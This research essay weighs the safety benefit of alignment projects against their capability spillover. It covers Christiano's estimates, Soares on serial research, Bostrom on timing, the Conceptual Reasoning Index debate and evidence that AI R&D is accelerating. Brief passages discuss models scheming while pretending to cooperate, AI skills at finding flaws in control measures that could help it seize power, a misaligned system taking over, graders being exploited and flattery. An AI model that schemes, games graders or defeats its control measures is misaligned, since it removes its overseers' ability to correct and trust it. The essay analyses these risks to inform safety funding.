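| Project | Cost | Safety work | Capability work | Ratio | Net benefit | Net benefit per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
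| Large | $1 million | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Cheap | $100,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Clean | $500,000 | 1 | 0 | Infinite | 1 | 2 |

A researcher who can work on only one of these projects next year, and who doesn't have to find the money, should choose the large project because it has the highest net benefit. A foundation with $1 million should compare projects by net benefit per dollar. If it can find ten projects like the cheap one, funding them all will produce a net benefit of 15, compared with 9 from the large project. If it can find only one, it should fund that and look for the next best use of the remaining $900,000.

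Ranking by ratio makes sense when spillover is the scarce resource. For example, several safety groups might agree to add no more than 1 unit of capability work between them in a year. They could use that allowance on the large project and get 10 units of safety work, or on two cheap projects and get only 4. They could also do the clean project, which uses none of the allowance.

The ranking also depends on X. With X at 3, the large project's net benefit per $1 million falls to 7 and the cheap project's to 5, so the large one takes the lead. With X at 10, the large project breaks even, the cheap one does harm, and only the clean one is worth funding. A funder who is unsure of X can still prefer one project to another if the first has the higher net benefit at every plausible value of X.

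Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, gave governments and foundations a different reason to consider ratios. They defined alignment as the extent to which AI systems act as their developers intend. Alignment work can reduce the risk of large-scale accidents and misuse, but it also makes AI systems more useful to the companies that sell them. The paper recommended prioritizing the work that reduces risk most for each increase in usefulness.

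Their main reason was that companies already have a strong incentive to make their products more useful. If a foundation funds work that mostly does this, its money may only replace what a company would have spent anyway. A high ratio is therefore a sign that the foundation's money will pay for work that wouldn't otherwise be done. This ratio differs slightly from the one in the rules above, because a system can become more useful to customers without any general advance in capabilities.

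Guest and colleagues did not set a fixed minimum ratio. They expected that a foundation spending heavily on alignment would run out of the projects with the highest ratios, and that the best remaining project might then have a fairly low ratio. A foundation can reasonably keep funding projects with lower ratios until the next one would do no net good, or until the money would do more good elsewhere.

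## Can a project matter for safety and still be negligible for capabilities?

A project can matter for safety and still be negligible for capabilities, because the capabilities field is so much larger. Ten new researchers add 10% to a field of 100 but only 0.1% to a field of 10,000. A grant's supporters may therefore be right that it is too small to affect AI capabilities but large enough to affect AI safety. Whether they are right depends on how much the grant's work resembles ordinary capability research, and on how many other people are already working on whatever it speeds up.

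### A larger fraction of a smaller field

In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session on a forum, Christiano was asked to imagine that, a hundred years later, his research had turned out to be bad for the long-term future, and to say what had gone wrong. He listed several possibilities in roughly descending order of plausibility. Crowding out better researchers and persuading people of false conclusions were near the top, and hastening dangerous AI was last. He thought that might happen if nobody could build influential AI systems without alignment techniques, or if those techniques convinced developers that they could profit from such systems.

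He wasn't very worried about this. Even if he worked full-time on advancing AI, he would be "a small part of that effort", whereas he was "a much larger fraction" of the work that people would miss if AI moved faster. He also wasn't trying to advance AI, and he doubted that people often change the world a great deal by accident. He made an exception for fields like biosecurity, where it seems easier to do harm than good.

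Unlike the small-share argument, Christiano's argument uses both numbers that a funder needs. He said it would fail if alignment work wasn't really helping, but that he would then have more important reasons to stop doing that work.

A reader replied that a few safety researchers could contribute as much to capabilities as a much larger group of ordinary researchers, because if safety researchers are broadly right about AI safety, they are probably also right about some important things that most of the field has got wrong. The reader still agreed with Christiano's overall point.

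But better judgement about AI should also improve a team's safety work. If it multiplies both the team's safety benefit and its capability spillover by five, the ratio between them stays the same. The objection succeeds only if better judgement increases spillover by a larger factor than it increases safety benefit.

Some safety researchers doubt that safety research speeds up AI much. They agree that their colleagues have many ideas more interesting than building larger models, but they think most of those ideas make little difference to progress, because the field has usually gained more by spending money on scale. On this view, safety-minded people have sped up AI mainly when they set out to advance it, as when OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3, and much less through the side effects of safety research.

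### Multiplying three guesses

A later version of Christiano's argument puts numbers on it. It uses three quantities:

- A is the number of researchers working to prevent catastrophes from AI, divided by the number of all AI researchers. The estimate uses 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety work.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore spillover when choosing projects, compared with how much they would speed them up by working on capabilities directly. The estimate uses 10%.
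- C is the acceleration weight. The estimate uses 10, because safety research is only one of several useful things that people do to prepare for advanced AI.

The harm from the spillover, as a fraction of the value of the safety work, is A × B × C. With these guesses, it is between 1% and 10%.

To see why, suppose a project employs a fraction p of all safety researchers. If they are as productive as their colleagues, a year of their work brings safety research forward by p years. They make up a fraction A × p of AI researchers, so their spillover brings capabilities forward by A × B × p years. Multiplying by the acceleration weight, C, converts this into A × B × C × p years of lost safety research. Dividing this loss by the benefit, p, gives A × B × C, which doesn't depend on the project's size, as in the race.

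Suppose 100 of 10,000 AI researchers work on safety, and a project employs five of the 100 for a year. It brings safety research forward by 5% of a year, or about 18 days. If the five had worked on capabilities instead, they would have brought capabilities forward by about 4.4 hours. With a B of 10%, the project's spillover is 10% of that, or 26 minutes. With an acceleration weight of 10, those 26 minutes offset 4.4 hours of safety research, which is 1% of the 18 days.

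If 1,000 of the 10,000 researchers worked on safety, the five-person team's spillover would still be 26 minutes. But the team would bring safety research forward by only 44 hours, because it would be a smaller share of the safety field. The harm would rise to 10% of the benefit, so Christiano's argument gets weaker as the safety field grows.

### How much does safety work resemble capability work?

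People who worry about spillover often accept the form of this estimate but disagree about B. Many seem to think that safety researchers speed up capabilities about as much as they would by working on capabilities directly, which makes B equal to 1. Some put B closer to 10 for the most useful alignment research. The table shows how the harm from spillover changes with B when the acceleration weight stays at 10.

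| B | Cost if 1% of AI researchers work on safety | Cost if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% of the safety benefit | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

At 100%, a project does as much harm as good. Spillover is a minor consideration if B is 0.1 but decisive if B is 10, because at 10 the average safety project does at least as much harm as good.

A value of 10 could occur if a safety problem were the main obstacle to using AI, even though it means that people advance capabilities ten times as much when they are trying to do something else. For example, companies can't rely on a model that confidently states falsehoods, so research on honesty could be worth more to them than another gain in raw ability. Greater commercial value brings in money for more research, though it isn't the same as greater general capability.

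A company that noticed such an opportunity would probably move its own capability researchers onto the problem, which would soon make the safety team's contribution redundant. A very high B is therefore most believable for problems whose importance companies have overlooked. The argument that safety researchers see things others miss is also strongest for these problems.

The estimate also assumes that the project improves safety as much per person as the rest of the field does. If it achieves only a tenth as much, the harm from its spillover rises from 1–10% of the benefit to 10–100%. People often disagree about whether a project does more harm than good because they disagree about whether it makes AI safer at all.

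### Corrections to the estimate

The acceleration weight of 10 is based on the assumption that safety research makes up a tenth of everything that helps the world prepare for AI. But the estimate leaves out factors besides capability research that bring advanced AI closer, such as more computing power, experience with products and a growing workforce. If capability research accounts for less than 30% of what brings advanced AI closer, the estimated harm from acceleration falls from between 1% and 10% to at most 3%. A reasonable guess is about 1%.

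A similar guess starts from the size of the whole workforce. If 10% more people worked on capabilities, progress might speed up by only 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and so much depends on compute. If 10% of all AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about spillover, the speedup would be even smaller, probably under 1%, because they wouldn't be trying to cause it. That would bring advanced AI forward by less than four days for each year of their work.

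These two corrections overlap because both rely partly on the importance of compute, so a funder shouldn't apply one on top of the other. Safety research also suffers from crowding and compute shortages. If 10% more safety researchers would also speed up their field by only 3%, the benefit shrinks by as much as the spillover, and that correction cancels out.

Avoiding spillover can also do more harm than the spillover itself. Suppose the safety field's work is worth 100 units and its spillover cancels 10, the top of the original range, which leaves 90. If researchers eliminate all spillover by abandoning 30% of their topics, at most 70 units remain. But if B is 1 and a tenth of AI researchers work on safety, the spillover cancels all 100 units, and abandoning those topics is well worth it.

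The loss would probably exceed 30%, because the researchers would crowd into the remaining topics, where the easiest discoveries would run out sooner. One guess is that avoiding topics loses two to four times as much value as a proportional cut in all safety work. If it loses twice as much, only 40 units would remain. A factor of four is impossible for a restriction this large, because the loss would exceed everything the researchers produce, but it could hold for a smaller one. Either way, giving up much safety work makes little sense if spillover reduces its value by only a few per cent.

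### Redundancy reduces the benefit too

Supporters of dual-use projects often argue that companies would soon have made the same advance anyway. The forum post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* urges caution about this argument. Companies have strong incentives to advance capabilities and much weaker ones to work on alignment, so the post recommends a higher standard of proof for claims that alignment requires capability work. It adds that the few alignment researchers have little time to find and spread the counterarguments.

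Strong incentives make a project more likely to be redundant, but redundancy can also reduce its safety benefit. Suppose a team develops a general training technique because it would help AI systems do alignment research. If companies would have found the technique three months later anyway, the team has only made better alignment assistants available three months sooner. It has done little harm but also little good, and the money would have been better spent elsewhere.

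The same reasoning applies to training a larger model early to study its dangers. Much of the apparent value comes from making easy discoveries first, but safety researchers could still make those discoveries when larger models arrive anyway. Until then, they can work on problems that existing models already have.

A project can avoid this difficulty if its safety benefit comes from something companies neglect and its spillover contributes to something they already pursue intensively. Whether such projects exist became a practical question in 2026, when researchers began trying to make AI systems better at the kinds of thinking that alignment research needs.

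### The dispute over conceptual reasoning

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) explains the aim of this work, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out with Anthropic. Conceptual reasoning is thinking about questions where there is little evidence and no practical way to check the answer, so people have to rely on argument. Philosophy is the standard example. Cooper adds that much safety work is about AI systems more capable than any human, which have no obvious precedent, and that people may have to get some of this work right the first time.

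AI companies train models mainly on tasks with plenty of data and reliable feedback, so models tend to be worse at other tasks. But once AI can do safety work as well as human experts, it may produce far more of it than humans do. Cooper and colleagues therefore think it matters a lot how early AI acquires safety skills relative to dangerous ones.

The index combines three tests. In the first, models rate arguments about subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, and the researchers compare the ratings with those of human experts. The second checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For instance, a model shouldn't consider two events happening together more likely than either one. The third has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about situations in which somebody can predict the model's behaviour or it deals with near copies of itself.

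A critic of this kind of work argued that alignment research and capability research have the same bottlenecks. Models have poor judgement, reason badly about messy questions and become unreliable when nobody can check their answers. Fixing any of these would also make them better at AI research. The critic thought it hard to believe three things at once:

- It is easy to make models better at the skills that safety research needs.
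- Those skills overlap with the ones that capability research needs.
- Companies have already made all the easy improvements in capabilities.

If the first two are true, there seem to be easy improvements in capabilities that companies have missed, which contradicts the third.

The critic also doubted the safety benefit. People have to trust AI before they can leave important alignment research to it, and the critic expected trust to be harder to achieve than competence. Some safety work also wouldn't go much faster with better models. A campaigner trying to get a law through Congress would gain little from having next year's AI now, but would lose time if faster progress brought advanced AI closer.

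### Teaching a model Ainu

One of the researchers working on conceptual reasoning replied that all three statements can be true. For example, one of the few living speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, might want AI models to be able to do everything in it, including debate ethics. That speaker could surely make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu, but couldn't make them much better at debating ethics in English, even though the two skills overlap heavily.

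The example works because debating in Ainu requires knowing both how to debate and how to speak Ainu. Companies have put enormous effort into reasoning and argument but very little into Ainu. A small amount of work can therefore supply the missing knowledge of Ainu without improving the debating ability that the two skills share. An overlap between skills contradicts the other two statements only if the easy improvements lie within the overlap.

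The researcher suggested that philosophy may be similar. While working on decision theory questions, the team sometimes saw older Claude models recommend an action "because 0>1", although the researcher did not remember them making such mathematical mistakes elsewhere. The models apparently had the mathematical skill but failed to use it in an unfamiliar setting. A few training examples might correct that without teaching the models any new mathematics.

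The method also affects how much a project advances capabilities. A new training technique will usually work for many subjects, so companies can apply it to coding or AI research. A dataset of recorded discussions between philosophers is much more specific. The researcher preferred building such datasets, partly because companies would probably soon discover any generally useful technique on their own.

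Creativity is a harder case, since both alignment research and capability research need it. The reply was based on how companies train models on mathematics and coding. A model makes a vast number of attempts and a program rewards the ones that work, so even one brilliant solution in a billion attempts gets rewarded. There is no such program for philosophy, and a grader would be very unlikely to recognise the one original insight and might reward answers that are confused or that exploit the grader's weaknesses. Someone who wanted more inventive AI researchers would therefore train models directly on AI research rather than on philosophy.

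As for trust, the researcher argued that existing models are aligned enough for ordinary improvements to make them more useful. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 is much more helpful with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1, and models could become similarly more helpful with conceptual work.

The Ainu example shows that the three statements can all be true, but it doesn't show that conceptual reasoning is as easy to isolate as Ainu. A language is unusually easy to separate from the rest of what a model knows. But judging an argument without being able to check the answer may be part of choosing a research direction or designing a new kind of model, which is what the critic feared. Another participant thought the effect would be small, because progress in capabilities seems to depend on a few narrow skills, such as running large training systems, that have little to do with evaluating philosophical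 arguments.

### Dangerous skills that companies neglect

The researcher who defended the work was more worried about skills that would help an AI seize power but that companies have little reason to teach. One example is finding flaws in the measures developers use to control an untrustworthy AI. Almost nobody is trying to improve such skills, so a small project could advance them a long way.

A small project can have a large safety benefit because the safety field is small. For the same reason, it can do a lot of harm if it advances a dangerous skill that few people work on. The five-person team is 0.05% of all AI researchers, but there might be only 20 other people in the world whose work makes models better at finding such flaws. In that case, the team would be 20% of the effort if it worked on that skill directly. In the three-part estimate, A would be 100 safety researchers divided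 by 25 people, or 400% instead of 1%. With B still at 10% and C at 10, the harm would be four times the safety benefit. A month's progress in one dangerous skill may deserve a much lower weight (C) than a month's progress in AI as a whole, but even with a weight of 1, the harm would be 40% of the benefit.

Conceptual reasoning could itself be a neglected danger. williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that current models are already somewhat misaligned and are safe largely because they are weak at it. Stronger conceptual reasoning could lead them to scheme, meaning to pursue their own aims while pretending to cooperate. This might happen before their other abilities had improved much, leaving people less time to use reasonably safe models for narrower research tasks.

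In a passage that williawa quotes, supporters of the work called this "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but they expected conceptual reasoning to speed up safety research more than it would speed up scheming. williawa expects it to speed up scheming more.

Neither side's position depends on how much companies spend. A greater tendency to scheme, like misuse of the repair tool, lowers the project's safety benefit rather than adding to its capability spillover, and it could make that benefit negative.

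### Which pool of effort to use

A funder should compare each of a project's effects with everything else that produces the same effect. For general capabilities, that includes companies' research, their growing stock of compute and what they learn from their products. For the ability to defeat control measures, it may be the work of only a handful of people. For the safety benefit, it is other work on the same problem, which may be far smaller than the safety field as a whole.

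One project can therefore make up a different share of the spending on each skill. A dataset of philosophical arguments might account for a large part of the world's effort to improve conceptual reasoning and a negligible part of its effort to improve coding. The funder then needs to know how much better conceptual reasoning improves coding. If it barely does, the comparison with capability spending is irrelevant to most of what the project does. If it helps a lot, companies have overlooked a cheap way to improve general capabilities, and the project's budget greatly understates its spillover.

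A neglected skill also may not stay neglected. Scientists have to interpret messy results and decide which questions are worth asking, so companies that want AI to do science have a commercial reason to improve its conceptual reasoning. As they put more effort into this, the harm and benefit of a small outside project should both shrink.

### What would settle the question of transfer?

The evidence so far is mixed. Training models on logic problems has improved their results on unrelated mathematics tests. Asking a model to think step by step began as a simple way to get better answers and helped lead to the reasoning models companies now sell. The critic saw this as a warning that a narrow improvement may rest on a general mechanism.

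People who develop capabilities, though, often report that training on one kind of task doesn't carry over very far, at least at smaller scales. They regard longer reasoning and training models to follow instructions as partial exceptions. One supplier says an engineer may spend a week building a training task to fix a single failure in a leading model, which would hardly be worthwhile if a few such tasks improved everything. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* argues that models need far more data than humans to learn a given ability and tend to learn a shallow version of it. But making models larger improves them at nearly everything. If that is right, a small dataset should have modest spillover, while a project that makes larger models cheaper to train would have a great deal.

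The index's results are also mixed. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other tests but not on this one, so conceptual reasoning does not always improve with general ability. However, Cooper and colleagues also found that scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, before they published the index, and ordinary training probably produced most of that rise. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of an achievable maximum of about 91. If companies close the rest of that gap without help, a project aimed at conceptual reasoning will only have made the improvement happen sooner.

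MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, which describes a research stream for trainees, also allows that default training could make some of the relevant skills worse, for example by teaching models to flatter their users. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* raises the question of whether training on mathematics and code damages philosophical ability, which it says has received little analysis. Researchers could investigate this by testing copies of a model saved at different stages of training. If philosophical ability falls while coding ability rises, the two are more separate than the critic supposes. But this wouldn't show that training on philosophy leaves coding unchanged, because transfer could be stronger in one direction than in the other.

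In a more direct experiment, researchers would train one copy of a model on the philosophical dataset and another copy on an equal amount of ordinary text. They would compare the two on conceptual reasoning, on AI research and on finding flaws in control measures. They would need to repeat this with models of different sizes, since transfer that is absent in small models could appear in large ones. They should also apply the training method to coding data to find out whether a company could reuse the method. The critic promised to reconsider if somebody improved a narrow skill by a method that didn't work for other skills.

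Even a good experiment may not be sensitive enough. Suppose a dataset would bring safety research forward by two weeks. At an acceleration weight of 10, its benefit and harm would cancel out if it also brought general capabilities forward by about a day and a half. If leading models gain one point a month on a test of AI research, a day and a half corresponds to about 0.05 points. The margin of error on Opus 5's index score was 2.1 points, more than 40 times as large. An experiment with that margin could detect a gain of several months in general capability, but not the difference between a worthwhile dataset and a harmful one.

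Companies' response to the dataset may be more informative. They test many possible sources of training data and have a strong incentive to use any that makes their models better at coding or AI research. The researcher who gave the Ainu example said he had proposed philosophical datasets to people who work on capabilities, and they often replied that the material was too unrelated to customers' uses to help much. Their lack of interest is modest evidence that transfer is weak. If they began asking for the data, a funder should raise its estimate of the spillover.

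## How much harm does bringing advanced AI slightly nearer do?

Suppose a project brings safety research forward by five days and dangerous AI forward by six hours, a ratio of 20 to 1. Whether the project is worth funding also depends on the acceleration weight, w. Measured in days of safety research, its net effect is 5 − 0.25w.

| Acceleration weight | Safety research needed to make up for the six hours | Net effect |
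|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 5 days gained |
| 1 | 6 hours | 4.75 days gained |
| 10 | 2.5 days | 2.5 days gained |
| 100 | 25 days | 20 days lost |

The project breaks even at a weight of 20. Anyone who thinks faster AI progress is good in itself would assign a negative weight and count the six hours as a second benefit.

### Why Christiano chose a weight of about 10

Christiano used a weight of 10 when he multiplied his three guesses. In a 2023 comment under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he explained that when AI arrives a month sooner, the world loses a month of safety research and a month of everything else people do to prepare. He asked whether there are two, ten or a hundred other kinds of preparation about as important as safety research, which would imply weights of roughly 3, 11 and 101.

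Other preparations might include laws, defences against new weapons, safeguards against a small group using AI to seize power, and decisions about how to treat AI systems that may have minds of their own. But some of this work can wait. If people could hand a problem to a trustworthy superintelligence later and lose nothing by the delay, an earlier arrival doesn't harm work on that problem, so that work shouldn't count towards the weight.

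Christiano called 10 a reasonable conservative guess for the time. He thought the weight had been much lower in the past, when hardly anyone was doing useful preparation, and he expected it to rise as the world responded to AI. Oddly, this implies that faster progress does little harm while society ignores AI but a great deal once it is busy preparing.

The guess also assumes that each kind of preparation advances steadily with time, and some kinds probably don't. If a legislature will pass an AI law only after a serious accident, an extra month without an accident doesn't bring the law any closer.

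### Do small advances compound?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* gives another reason to worry about small amounts of spillover. Progress builds on earlier progress, so a slight push today might bring dangerous AI much nearer. The post illustrates this with two rising curves, one of which starts slightly higher and reaches the danger level far sooner.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the "small" push in the drawing was as much progress as everybody else would make in a third to a half of the remaining time. He also pointed out that exponential growth doesn't magnify a time saving. If capability at time t is C₀e^(kt), an advance that multiplies it by 1 + ε brings every later milestone forward by

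ln(1 + ε)/k

and the answer is the same whenever the advance happens. If capability doubles every year, a 1% advance saves about five days, whether researchers make it now or in five years.

The result also holds for faster-than-exponential growth, provided that the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. An advance then brings every later milestone forward by exactly the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same advance. A funder who has measured a project's spillover as six hours therefore doesn't need to adjust that figure for compounding.

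The harm would be greater if the advance also sped up later research, for instance by attracting investors. The post argues that this happens, because more impressive models bring in more money. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts reported that a first look at data on AI and other technologies had found no sign that a large advance changes the later rate of progress. The commenter called this work "super preliminary", so it is only weak evidence against the post's claim. A funder who expects a project to attract investment should add that effect to the six hours instead of raising the weight.

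### Research that extra people cannot speed up

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that alignment progress can be weighed against capabilities progress at any fixed rate. He has occasionally heard researchers defend their work by saying it advances alignment more than capabilities, for example by two units to one. He objects that some alignment research is serial, meaning each step has to wait for the one before, so hiring more people cannot make up for lost time.

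In his simplified example, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them all at once. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If advanced AI is 26 years away, researchers can finish the 25-year pieces with a year to spare. If a project completes all 900 person-years of divisible work but brings AI forward by two years, it produces a huge amount of safety research for modest spillover, but the 25-year pieces will be unfinished when AI arrives in 24 years.

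In the race between safety and capabilities, the safety work therefore finishes only when both its serial and divisible parts are done. A project that speeds up only the divisible part doesn't change the finishing date if the serial part takes longer, so its s/f is zero. A funder who accepts Soares's view should lower the estimated safety benefit of such projects. Also raising the acceleration weight for this reason would count the problem twice.

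Soares thinks the serial part is large because of how past theories developed. Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each seem to have needed someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong ideas, which a later generation learns well enough to replace. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years of intense effort just before advanced AI arrives won't be enough. He thinks the study of existing models' behaviour is much easier to divide among many people working at the same time.

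Christiano disagreed, writing that Soares "doesn't really present any evidence or argument" for the claim that alignment is serial while capability research can proceed in parallel. That is a little harsh, because the historical comparisons are some evidence. But they come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which, as another critic noted, are unusually serial. Engineering often speeds up greatly when a country at war assigns more people to it. A defender of Soares answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle. So the two sides mostly disagree about whether alignment requires a new theory or only a long series of improvements to methods that already partly work.

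Capability research might also have a serial part. If it does, spillover brings dangerous AI nearer only when it speeds up that part, and a safety project that speeds up only the divisible part of capability research does no harm. Soares's argument depends on capability research having little serial work left.

AI could shorten the time that serial research takes, since the 25 years in the example reflect how fast people think and how long one generation of scientists takes to replace another. But according to one rough forecast, most areas of capability research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because success in capabilities is easier to measure and depends more on engineering than on new ideas.

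### Which months are worth the most?

Using a single weight means counting every lost month equally. Christiano thought months close to the arrival of dangerous AI are much more valuable than earlier ones, because by then more people take the risks seriously and researchers have systems on which they can study those risks. He guessed that most of the safety community's work at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe.

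A critic of Soares put a number on the late period. It runs from when people understand the basic shape of the systems that will become advanced AI until those systems are strongly superintelligent. The critic guessed that each doubling of its length is worth about 0.5–1% of the value of the future. If a doubling is worth v, shortening a period of T months by one month costs

v × log₂(T/(T − 1))

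If the period would otherwise last four years, shortening it by a month loses about 0.015–0.03% of the future. If it would otherwise last one year, the loss is about 0.06–0.13%, or four times as much.

Sceptics questioned whether ordinary spillover changes the length of this period. A discovery might bring the period's beginning and end forward equally, in which case it does no harm by this measure. One commenter thought the period probably had a negative length, because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of.

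The idea of a *safety tax* helps explain why the late months might matter more. The tax is how much people must invest in safety, relative to capabilities, to keep a technology safe at a given level of power. Some dangers need a single solution, such as building with materials that don't burn, while others, such as threats to computer security, need continual work. For many technologies, the tax probably starts low, rises to a peak and then settles at a lower level once researchers have found good solutions.

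According to one tentative account, the risk from AI peaks when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as a person would find it hard to build an independent power base or run their own leading laboratory. By the time AI is far beyond human ability, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of making it safe. Between these stages, AI may have automated capability research while still being much worse at safety research, so the gap between the two could widen very quickly.

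If it is right, the weight depends on which stretch of development a project shortens. A method that makes today's models slightly better at programming might only make the peak arrive sooner without shortening it, while a method that speeds up automated AI research would shorten the peak itself. Making the peak arrive sooner still does some harm, because people also use the time before it to prepare, but a funder has good reason to give a much higher weight to projects that shorten the peak.

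### The case for faster progress

The strongest recent case for a low or negative weight comes from Bostrom, who first proposed differential technological development. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. On the most generous assumption, that all deaths would stop the moment it arrived, bringing it six hours nearer would save more than 40,000 lives.

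In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, provided that it doesn't kill everyone. If x is the chance that it does, launching it immediately gives people longer lives on average than never launching it when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. Since people can also wait for safety research to lower x, Bostrom went on to calculate the best delay. It usually came to less than ten years, unless the starting risk was very high and safety research was slow.

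His figures also give a rough threshold for when a one-month delay is worthwhile. Someone with 40 years left and a constant risk of death has about a 0.2% chance of dying in any given month. For that person, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points, or slightly less if that chance is already substantial. The critic of Soares valued a month at 0.06–0.13% of the future, even when the late period lasts only a year. If a month's delay improves the odds by roughly that much, people alive today would do better without it.

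The result depends on whom one counts. Bostrom considered only existing people and left future generations for later work. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from living, so if those generations count, even 0.06% of the future far outweighs a month of deaths. Bostrom acknowledges his earlier work showing that, from this wider perspective, very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

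Even for existing people, the best course in many of Bostrom's scenarios is to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would make their fastest progress on safety in the weeks and months after they first had the finished system to study. He thinks small changes to the length of this pause probably matter more than equally small changes to the date when advanced AI becomes possible. Spillover that only affects that date could therefore be harmless or even helpful, provided that the pause happens. If competition between companies prevents the pause, faster progress means an earlier launch with less safety research behind it.

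Another argument concerns *overhang*, the gap between what AI could do with existing computing power and knowledge and what people have got it to do. Shah worried that actively slowing AI down would let unused computing power and better algorithms accumulate, making it easier for a later misaligned system to take over. Using each improvement as it becomes available makes progress smoother.

Christiano gave an example with numbers. If AI looks a year more advanced today, dangerous AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because building data centres, training researchers and developing products all take time. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later. If later years are worth twice as much, the two cancel out:

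−1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

If later years were worth ten times as much, the same sum would come to +4 and acceleration would be very good. Christiano instead thought that faster progress had probably stopped being beneficial around the time of GPT-3, and that in 2023 it was probably harmful, though less harmful than people who ignored overhang believed. He admitted that he might be wrong about 2023 if really good safety work only began once there were systems on which to study the risks.

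*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replied that closing an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities sooner. One commenter said that closing the gap early would still clearly be good if somebody were almost certain to close it later and if closing it early didn't change subsequent progress by attracting investment or leading to further discoveries. If the gap were the only thing preventing dangerous AI, closing it would clearly be bad. A funder can seldom be sure of either condition for a clear benefit, so overhang is a better reason to lower the weight somewhat than to set it to zero.

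### How valuable are months now?

Christiano's figure of 10 dates from 2023, and recent evidence suggests that much less time is left. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying AI research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively judged that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

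The size of the speedup is uncertain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

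Full recursive self-improvement is the point at which AI systems improve their successors largely by themselves. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that a naive extrapolation puts this point less than a year away, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

If the whole field moved twice as fast, a fixed amount of capability work would bring dangerous AI forward by half as much time, because others would have needed only half as long to do that work. The example project would bring it forward by three hours instead of six. But the late period would also be half as long, and by the rule about doublings each hour of it would be worth twice as much, so the two effects would cancel out. By that rule, a given piece of capability work does more harm when less work remains, regardless of how fast researchers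 are working.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now argues for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. He made this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

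Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will start by waiting only 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait could become longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

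Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous stage. Waiting 14 days for each generation would total 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, if each one delayed everything after it and rival companies waited too.

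These proposals show that people on both sides of the argument place a high value on a few weeks near the end. They don't give a value for w, because neither Amodei nor Häggström says how much safety research would make up for losing those weeks. For scale, it would take 240 projects like the one in the table to use up the time gained from one 60-day wait.

A legally required wait would also reduce the harm from some spillover. If every company had to hold back each new model for 60 days, a safety project's side effects might make a model arrive sooner but couldn't shorten those 60 days. The lost time would come from the period before the wait, which is less valuable, so a funder could reasonably give spillover a lower weight than if companies used each model to help develop the next as soon as it was trained.

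## What do past cases show about spillover from safety work?

The six hours of acceleration in the last example was an invented figure. Real cases give a better idea of how large spillover can be, because several safety projects that were small at the time later contributed to products, model designs and companies that are now very important. Nobody has measured the spillover in these cases, but some of the people involved have published guesses and argued about them in detail.

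### Learning from human feedback

Companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. The method came largely out of safety research. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula that rewards the system for doing well. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for a task like cleaning a table, and a rough one may reward behaviour that nobody wants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues connected this difficulty to the worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from ours, and looked for a way to replace the formula with human judgement.

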